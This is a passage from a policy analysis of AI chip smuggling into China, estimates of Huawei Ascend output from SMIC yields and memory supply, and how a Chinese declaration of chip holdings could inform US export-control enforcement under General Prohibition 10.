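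As a check, researchers searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for banned individual cards. The listings that gave stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of about 100,000 chips. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not be on a public website.

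The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Grunewald and Fist based their range of 38 to 150 vendors on the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of about 70, which their own searches roughly matched. Epoch reused that range and most of their assumptions about sales per vendor. ChinaTalk's total adds Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 for 2024 to 312,000 from a similar simulation for 2025. The 2025 figure was raised from 240,000 because of news of the Supermicro case, the largest in Epoch's database. Much of the agreement therefore comes from one newspaper's count and one indictment. Only Epoch's diversion estimate uses a substantially different method, and it depends on the borrowed detection rate.

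The estimates also differ in how they account for chip models. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100. Epoch used the mix of models in the CNAS estimate and put the same chips at 103,000 H100-equivalents, because about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumed that half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed, which explains much of the gap between ChinaTalk's 452,000 and Epoch's 660,000.

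### Documented cases and the officials' figure

Other researchers have counted only what they could document. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would have contained about 450 chips.

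The chips C4ADS counted total about a thousandth of Epoch's median estimate. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, and its procurement records covered about six months. It believes its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Trade statistics suggest a much larger number. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the gap would be about 85,000 chips. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because importers often record where goods were made and exporters record where they are going next. If this gap does come from smuggling, Chinese customs has been publishing evidence of it.

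Two senior officials from the Biden administration gave by far the lowest estimate for the whole country, about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Their estimate appeared in a 2025 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Bloomberg reported on plans for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would use more than 115,000 of these chips. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000.

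| Source | What the figure covers | Central figure | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,500 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | Documented purchases and shipments, 2023 to early 2026 | 56 chips and 50 shipments | None; a count of cases |
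| Biden administration officials | Restricted chips in China | about 25,000 chips | None given |

The officials' figure of 25,000 may have covered only chips that investigators had traced. If so, Epoch's detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 100,000, close to the CNAS estimate for 2024. The officials also belonged to an administration that left office in January 2025, before most of the smuggling in Epoch's model took place. But if 25,000 was the government's best estimate of the total, it would suggest either that the researchers' models' estimates are much too high or that Washington knew very little.

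Later reporting makes the low figure harder to believe. In November 2026 The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* described shipments of at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips, arranged with the help of a Megaspeed executive. Grunewald, citing the same report, puts the number of banned chips that reached China at about 240,000, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* describes them as mostly H100s and H200s. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how much these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the claim is right, this one network moved more chips than all twelve cases in Epoch's database combined.

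### Working out the unexplained remainder

ChinaTalk's figures illustrate how to calculate the unexplained remainder, which is declared foreign chips minus recorded lawful sales. Zakaria estimated that China had lawfully imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000 at home. The total in the country is about 1.8 million, excluding roughly another million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

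The national total that China already publishes is nearly useless for estimating smuggling. For the end of 2025 it comes to about 1.61 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. ChinaTalk converts at 8-bit precision, but for most of the chips involved the ratio to an H100 is about the same at either precision. Subtracting lawful imports and domestic chips leaves about 250,000. However, ChinaTalk's ranges are 395,000 to 570,000 for lawful imports and 560,000 to 1.1 million for domestic chips, so the remainder could be anywhere from minus 60,000 to 655,000. The official total is therefore consistent with both no smuggling and Epoch's median estimate.

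A declaration that merely separated foreign chips from domestic ones would remove the larger of those two errors. If ChinaTalk's medians were correct and China reported honestly, the foreign total would be 912,000 H100-equivalents:

912,000 − 460,000 = 452,000

With a declaration, only the lawful sales would still be uncertain, and the remainder would be between 342,000 and 517,000, compared with ChinaTalk's range of 194,000 to 1.3 million without one. American officials could narrow the estimate further by asking Nvidia and AMD for their sales records.

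A count by model would narrow the estimate further, because several models have no lawful sales. The next table uses ChinaTalk's sales figures for every model except the H200, for which it uses Grunewald's estimate of how many have entered mainland China since Washington allowed sales. AMD's chips, about 22,000 H100-equivalents, make up the rest of the lawful total.

| Nvidia model | Lawful sales to China (chips) | H100-equivalents | What a declared chip would suggest |
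|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | Either a lawful stockpile or smuggling |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | Probably lawful, up to the number sold |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | Probably lawful, up to the number sold |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | Probably lawful, up to the number sold |
| H100 | 0 | 0 | Smuggling |
| H200 | about 40,000, all recent | about 40,000 | Either a licensed sale or smuggling |
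| B200, B300 | 0 | 0 | Smuggling |

Grunewald and Fist point out that Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2023, after the controls began, so Chinese companies could not stockpile it beforehand. If China declared 150,000 H100s, it would have almost no innocent explanation for them. The same is true of the B200 and B300.

The number of smuggled A100s would be harder to infer from a declaration. Nvidia sold the A100 freely around the world for about two years before the controls, and ChinaTalk regards its estimate of China's share as one of its least certain figures. If China declared 250,000 A100s, that would be 52,000 more than the 198,000 ChinaTalk estimates it acquired lawfully, but some of the excess could be chips that Chinese companies bought through distributors in other countries before August 2022 and shipped home lawfully. The excess could also understate smuggling, because ChinaTalk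 made no allowance for chips that burn out. If a tenth of the lawful A100s had failed, about 20,000 smuggled ones could replace them without raising the declared total above 198,000. The mix of models in the CNAS and Epoch estimates implies that smugglers brought in roughly 30,000 to 45,000 A100s in 2024, few enough that the uncertainty in the lawful total could easily hide them.

Even a dated purchase may not show whether chips were smuggled or lawfully stockpiled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a contract, from the second half of 2025 or early January 2026, under which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, bought four A100s. The seller was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate with links to the Chinese state, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The purchase looks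 suspicious, but the contract does not show when the chips entered China, and they could have been in a warehouse there since 2021. A chip's serial number might settle the question by showing when it was made, since an A100 made after August 2022 cannot have come from a lawful stockpile.

Those 52,000 A100s would be equivalent to only about 16,000 H100s, so the ambiguity would hardly change an estimate of China's computing power. How it is resolved could matter a great deal to the chips' owner, however, because it might determine whether the purchase was lawful.

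Licensed sales are making the H200 a less reliable sign of smuggling as well. Any H200 in China at the end of 2025 was almost certainly smuggled, but a declaration filed now would include about 40,000 lawful ones. If large-scale sales resumed, smuggled H200s would become steadily harder to identify, and Beijing could declare them more easily.

### What Washington would learn

There is a good case that Washington would learn little from a declaration, because public evidence already shows that smuggling is large and names many of the companies involved. Costello (2026), in a report for the data company WireScreen, used more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies that supplied or bought restricted Nvidia chips. According to Chinese financing filings mentioned by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned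 Nvidia servers inside China, although Moonshot disputes the filings. Public reporting has exposed even state-owned companies, as in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

US officials also learn about suspected smuggling before the public does. Epoch notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to a suspect buyer long before the indictment made the case public. An admission of 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would fall well within the range of published estimates, and it is hard to name a policy that officials would adopt at 500,000 but not at 300,000.

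Yet the government may well lack a good estimate of the total. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS and the chip companies lacked a clear picture of the scale, the geography and the main actors. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly limited its investigations inside China. Zakaria could only hope that Washington secretly had a credible figure. The officials' figure of 25,000 is less than a tenth of the lower bound of Epoch's interval, although Epoch's estimate covers an additional year and counts in H100-equivalents. If the officials were giving their real estimate and Epoch is roughly right, a truthful declaration would reveal far more chips than they expected.

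Nvidia takes the opposite view, calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". If Nvidia is right, an honest declaration would reveal few smuggled chips and do China little harm. But U.S. officials might not believe it. An official who had read Epoch's report and then saw China declare 30,000 H100s and no B200s would probably conclude that China was lying.

The declaration would add a lot to what is known about the scale of smuggling, but much less about the largest known networks. Nvidia and Beijing would also find it harder to dismiss a figure filed by the Chinese government than a simulation based on newspaper reports. Because China has every reason to understate the figure, Washington could treat it as a minimum.

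A declared total for smuggled chips would also supply the missing input in Epoch's model, the share of smuggling that has been detected. After discounts, the known cases come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If China declared 450,000, American investigators and journalists would know they had found about a third of the trade, whereas a total of 1.5 million would show that they had found only a tenth and that most of the routes were still undiscovered. Congress could use this share to decide how much more to spend on enforcement.

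Repeated declarations would reveal more than the first one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires an update at least every 90 days. If the number of B200s in China rose by 20,000 between two updates, US officials would know that a smuggling route was still open, roughly how many chips it carried, and when.

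## What domestic production figures would reveal

Many of the Ascend chips Huawei has built contain foreign parts that it obtained in breach of US controls, so declaring them could expose evasion even though, unlike smuggled Nvidia chips, they didn't have to be sneaked over the border. A detailed declaration would also help American officials work out how well China's factories run and which shortage limits them most. That could hurt Beijing more than admitting past smuggling, because Washington would learn which control to tighten next.

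### How China makes an AI chip

To make Ascend chips, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, first prints dozens of copies of the processor on a 12-inch silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Each copy is a logic die, and the share of dies that work is the die yield. SMIC's yield is low, partly because export controls stop it from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for the finest patterns. SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes with older machines, and each extra step can introduce defects.

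The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking thin dies and connecting them with vertical wires. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Some packages fail at this stage, usually wasting the good dies and memory inside them. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC.

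### Calculating output

Two limits determine how many chips Huawei can finish in a year:

Logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Memory limit = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Output can't exceed the lower of the two. Published figures for the 910C are enough for an example, though some of them are second-hand. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports numbers from a bank note that someone shared on social media. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, with 78 dies on each wafer and a die yield of 30 percent. Most of those wafers were for the older 910B, but the 910C simply uses two 910B dies. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent. For a full year of 84,000 wafers, the logic limit is:

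84,000 × 78 × 0.30 ÷ 2 × 0.80 ≈ 786,000 chips

For memory, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. If Huawei had all of those and no others, the memory limit would be:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 200,000 chips

In this example, Huawei finishes 200,000 chips and has nearly 1.5 million good logic dies left over, without memory for them. Patel and colleagues give a higher memory limit of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, apparently because they assumed less waste in packaging.

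### What a chip count gives away

Suppose China declared that it had made 786,000 910Cs in a year. The number alone would not reveal SMIC's yield. SMIC could have used 84,000 wafers at a yield of 30 percent, 42,000 at 60 percent or 168,000 at 15 percent. But an American analyst who already had an estimate of the wafers could turn the formula round:

Die yield = chips × 2 ÷ (wafers × 78 × 0.80)

If the analyst were confident that SMIC had used between 60,000 and 120,000 wafers, the yield would be between 21 and 42 percent. That is still a wide range, but the analyst could narrow it with each new declaration, because each would cover the same factories.

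SMIC publishes its revenue and the share of its factory capacity in use, which was 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That figure covers all its products, including many simple chips. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It is harder for outsiders to tell how many of those wafers become Ascends, because SMIC also makes phone processors for Huawei and AI chips for other Chinese companies. Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers would be less than a sixth of the 2025 capacity. A declaration that listed wafers by product, as the factory monitoring in some draft agreements would allow, would show how many were used for Ascends.

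The calculation also assumes that the supply of logic dies limited production. If Huawei had run out of memory instead, it would have finished fewer chips than its dies allowed, and the formula would give only a minimum yield. American officials would need to know how many unused dies Huawei had in stock to estimate the yield more precisely.

Huawei's designs already offer a hint about yields. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while those in the 910C are about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from SMIC. The reasoning is that defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

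Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

A yield of 30 percent on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 mm², compared with 78 of the larger dies, and at the same defect rate 48 percent of the smaller dies would work. Each wafer would supply about 34 chips before packaging losses, up from 12. A 950 has less than two thirds of the computing power of a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still provide nearly twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs. The real gain may be smaller, because the 950 uses a newer SMIC process that could have more defects.

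Public yield figures for SMIC are scarce and inconsistent. Morgan Stanley expected yields to rise from 30 percent in 2025 to 70 percent by 2027. Bloomberg, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported a yield of about 20 percent for the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Huawei rival. Knowing whether the true figure is now closer to 20 or 70 percent would help American officials judge whether the equipment controls are working.

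### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Estimates for 2025 varied widely. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 805,000, about four times the Commerce Department's figure.

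Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. McGuire's median case was one million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was much more pessimistic about Huawei in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written before the US approved H200 sales. It expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and put all of China's output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Another forecaster, The Substrate, expected Ascends made in China to provide about 80,000 B300-equivalents, a quarter of all the computing power it thought the country would acquire that year.

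| Source | Forecast for 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | 880,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million Ascends | 650,000 |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 155,000 to 400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, without foreign memory | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| The Substrate | 80,000 B300-equivalents | 200,000 |

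Much of the gap is probably due to memory. Epoch calculated how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support, and its total includes many chips that have no HBM.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
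| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's 950PR uses slower memory, which Patel and colleagues, writing a year earlier, had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The chip handles the stage in which a model reads a prompt. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Without the 950PR and the foreign memory, Epoch's total would fall to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, lower than any of the other forecasts.

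Even Epoch's number for Chinese HBM may be too high. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. CXMT could still be supplying Huawei with that older generation, so the figures don't rule out Epoch's estimate.

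*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to a shortage of advanced wafers, rather than memory, as the main problem. Memory may limit some companies and wafers others. Huawei has priority access to much of SMIC's output and may have spare dies, while a smaller designer may not get enough wafers. At 60,000 wafers a month and a 30 percent yield, SMIC could supply dies for more than six million 910Cs a year if it made nothing else, so the wafer shortage depends on how SMIC allocates its capacity.

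Washington's choice of controls depends on who is right. If Huawei declared 1.5 million unused logic dies, American officials would know that restricting memory was the quickest way to hold down its output, and that slowing SMIC would achieve little for now. If it declared a large stock of unused memory, they would concentrate on SMIC's machines instead. They could not determine which component was in short supply from a count of finished chips.

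Most of the other evidence points to memory as the constraint on domestic production. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for better access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

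### Logic dies from TSMC

The roughly 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC through Sophgo were enough for every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two. Even if nearly half the 2024 chips were 910Cs and a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed fewer than 2.8 million dies.

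Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used dies from both SMIC and TSMC. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Part of the evidence is that the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, is less powerful than the 910C. A low SMIC yield would also explain the 950's lower performance. The disagreement affects yield estimates because an analyst who counted TSMC's dies as SMIC's would greatly overestimate SMIC's yield.

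A declaration would show how many of Huawei's dies came from outside SMIC if it named the factory that made each die or gave SMIC's output by product. If Huawei's chips for the two years contained two million dies and SMIC had produced only 500,000 good ones, the other 1.5 million must have come from elsewhere. This would embarrass Beijing less than it seems, since Washington already knows that Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC for Huawei. A shortfall in later years would be more damaging. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. If Huawei's chips for 2027 contained more dies than SMIC had made, American officials would suspect that another front company was ordering from TSMC.

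US officials could respond by making TSMC and other foreign manufacturers investigate their customers more thoroughly. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, gives them the authority to do so. Patel and colleagues already consider the existing checks inadequate. They believe Huawei has also had TSMC make server processors and network switches, probably through shell companies. A declaration limited to AI chips would not cover those products.

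### Memory from South Korea

Most of Huawei's foreign memory came from Samsung, which probably sold much of it lawfully. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in that period, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

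Epoch AI estimated how much of this stockpile was left. It assumed that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch raised this to 430,000 because Huawei had probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, and it expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

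An inventory of unused memory would let Washington replace these assumptions with a number. Declaring it would reveal little wrongdoing, since buying the memory was legal, but it would show how long Huawei could keep producing the 910C without new supplies. That would be valuable to an official deciding whether to offer memory in exchange for a Chinese concession.

Even a count of chips by model would make smuggled memory harder to hide. The 950DT needs faster memory, in larger stacks, than the old Samsung stockpile can provide, so its memory must be Chinese or recently smuggled. If China declared that it had made 500,000 950DTs in 2026, but CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker could supply memory for only 240,000, as Epoch estimates, the other 260,000 would contain more than a million smuggled stacks, at four per chip. Beijing could reply that Chinese factories had made more memory than foreigners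 thought, but it would then have to show CXMT's production records, which might reveal a yield that it would rather keep secret.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into how HBM is smuggled into China. US rules ban the sale of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends mainly on its processor, so one smuggler designs processors too weak for data-centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship the packaged chips to Hong Kong. Couriers then take them into mainland China in luggage and cars, and workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw away the processors. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The investigation relies heavily on anonymous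 dealers and gives no figures for the trade's volume.

Huawei sells the 950's memory under its own brand names but has not disclosed where or how it is made, according to TrendForce. Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but having a design does not mean that a Chinese factory can make enough of the memory. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling it to China, so a register that recorded the maker of the memory in each 960DT would document a continuing violation.

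Washington could close the gap by judging a package by its attached memory as well as its processor. It doesn't need a Chinese declaration to do this, because the method is now public. A declaration would mainly show whether the new rule had worked. If the number of 950DTs and 960DTs kept rising faster than Chinese memory production, the smugglers would have found another route.

### Foreign machines and servicing

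Beijing would find it hardest to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that China's remaining gap is in lithography, advanced measuring equipment and the most advanced chips. SMIC makes its AI dies with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 model to some SMIC sites in September 2025, even though the machine can produce chips of the 910C's generation at higher cost. Huawei, which is building its own factories, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

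Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. New American controls often apply to Japanese and Dutch suppliers only months later, if at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT bought heavily in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which companies may not export controlled goods without a licence. Washington had still not listed it in September 2025.

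A list of the machines in each factory, with their serial numbers, would expose much of this. American officials could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records to find machines that had arrived through other countries or moved from a permitted factory to a restricted one. They could also see which production steps relied on a single foreign supplier. For HBM, one such step may be etching the vertical channels through each memory die. Epoch AI notes that US controls cover the etching machines made by the American company Lam Research but not those made by Tokyo Electron in Japan, so Washington could press the Japanese government to restrict Tokyo Electron's machines too.

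Maintenance records might be even more sensitive. Lithography machines need spare parts and skilled engineers for years after they are sold, so a ban on servicing could gradually reduce the output of existing factories, while a ban on new sales leaves installed machines running. Washington would have to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join a servicing ban, and records showing that their companies' engineers were sustaining Ascend production would strengthen its case. China could prepare by hoarding parts and training its own technicians, so the threat would be greatest soon after a declaration.

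Production records could also draw attention to equipment that the US has so far not restricted. Huawei plans to get around its lack of advanced lithography by bonding one logic die on top of another, a technique it intends to use in Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch found that most of the bonding machines this requires are free of US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi publishes these figures, so American officials can already see the trend, but the figures don't show which Chinese factories have the machines or how well they work.

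### Whether strong figures would help Beijing

Beijing might want to publish its production figures, rather than keep them secret as assumed so far, if they were good enough. McGuire writes that the Trump administration decided to approve H200 sales in December 2025 partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the export controls have largely backfired, according to Tom's Hardware. An official declaration of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, more than seven times what the Commerce Department had expected for 2025, would be much better evidence for this argument than any so far.

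Chinese state media already present the move to domestic chips as irreversible. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who say this is now true whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. If American officials believed this, they would see less point in keeping the controls and less reason to punish China for past evasion.

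China's production figures look strong only without the details. Those 1.5 million chips would have less than 4 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. In Epoch's breakdown, chips with foreign HBM provide about 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 percent. An official who saw where the memory came from would probably conclude that stopping the smuggling could cut Huawei's output almost in half once the stockpile ran out. With only the total, the same official might conclude that the controls had failed, so Beijing would have good reason to accept a count of finished chips but resist sharing production records.

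Strong figures could also lead Washington to tighten the controls. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC and CXMT would keep expanding, and concluded that the controls had too many gaps and should cover more Chinese companies. McGuire, who thinks Huawei is falling further behind, wants to keep the controls because they work. Supporters of the controls can cite either strong or weak production, so a strong figure would mainly sway officials who already doubted the controls. In December 2025, there were evidently enough such officials to change the policy on the H200.

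This gives China a possible motive to exaggerate its domestic output. It would also want to understate its smuggled chips, and the two lies would offset each other. If Beijing left 100,000 smuggled H100s out of its declaration and reported about 125,000 Ascend 910Cs that did not exist, the national total for computing power would still be right. Inspectors who visited the data centres would notice, but checks of electricity use or total capacity might not catch it. An agreement that capped each country's computing power would discourage China from exaggerating its output without also hiding chips, because the imaginary chips would use up part of its allowance.

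Beijing can also publicize its progress in chips without signing an agreement. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) presented this as part of a broad Chinese advance, and did not have to identify the supplier of the chip's memory.

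## How US enforcers could use a declaration

A declaration would help American investigators more as a lead than as proof. BIS could use a declared chip as grounds to cut a Chinese company off from its suppliers without going to court. Prosecutors seeking prison sentences would have to trace the chip back to its sellers and prove that they knew where it was going. Every arrest in the main smuggling cases so far took place outside mainland China, so the people most likely to go to prison would be dealers and brokers abroad, not the chips' owners.

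### The rules a declaration could trigger

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations continue to apply to goods after a sale, so a Malaysian company that lawfully buys an Nvidia server still needs an American licence to send it on to China.

According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS applied the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to any company that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, and widened the rule in 2024 to cover more chips and chipmaking machines. SMIC almost certainly uses some American tools to make Huawei's processors. In the US government's view, SMIC may therefore need an American licence to deliver a finished chip to Huawei, even though both companies are Chinese and the chip never leaves China.

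General Prohibition 10 matters most to whoever holds the chip now. It bans buying, using, storing, financing or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. Lichtenbaum (2025), a trade lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. A buyer therefore can't avoid liability by not asking. A company in Shenzhen that knowingly runs a smuggled H100 may be breaking American law every day it uses the chip.

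BIS used to apply this rule mainly to companies that had reported their own mistakes and needed permission to handle the goods again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS applied it more broadly by publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the controls. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft, and nobody who serviced one of them could then claim not to have known about the apparent violation. If a declaration gave BIS serial numbers, or even just addresses, it could publish a similar list of chips.

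A chip list would probably do less damage. An airliner on international routes has to land abroad, whereas a chip can stay in one building for its whole working life. In a statement quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so losing the manufacturer's help would not be a new penalty. The list would mostly worry banks, software suppliers and others that had never asked which chips their Chinese customers used.

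BIS could also put a declared owner on the Entity List without a conviction. It can list an organisation that is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or that might become involved in them. It added 42 Chinese organisations in March 2025 and another 23 that September. The Congressional Research Service points out that a listing covers only the named parts of a company, which leaves room to restructure. Huawei sold its phone business Honor in 2020, and Honor went back to buying American technology because BIS never listed it. A declaration that named the owner of each site, updated every 90 days, would make such restructuring much easier to see.

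Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties, generally without having to prove intent. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can bar a company from American exports altogether. Gerut reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods, against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

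### The Ascend guidance

US enforcers might treat even a declaration that listed only Chinese-made chips as an admission. In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, dated 13 May 2025, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of US export controls. It applied the same presumption to any Chinese-designed chip above the controls' performance limits.

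The argument starts with how a company gets a chip made. The designer sends its files to a factory, and the factory sends the finished chip back. Because the work almost always involves American software or equipment somewhere, BIS thinks there is a high probability that each of these transfers needed a licence. It thinks the same about any transaction involving certain companies on the Entity List, which include Huawei. If nobody had a licence, the chip was the product of a violation from the start, and anyone who knowingly uses it breaks General Prohibition 10. (Many of the 910B and 910C dies came from TSMC through a front company, which gives BIS a second and simpler reason to treat those chips as illicit.)

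A day after the American and Chinese governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva, BIS stated in its first press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It almost immediately replaced the sentence with a warning about the "risks" of using the chips. That is closer to the guidance itself, in which BIS writes that using them "risks violating" the controls. The stronger version still appears in other people's summaries, including one by the Congressional Research Service four months later.

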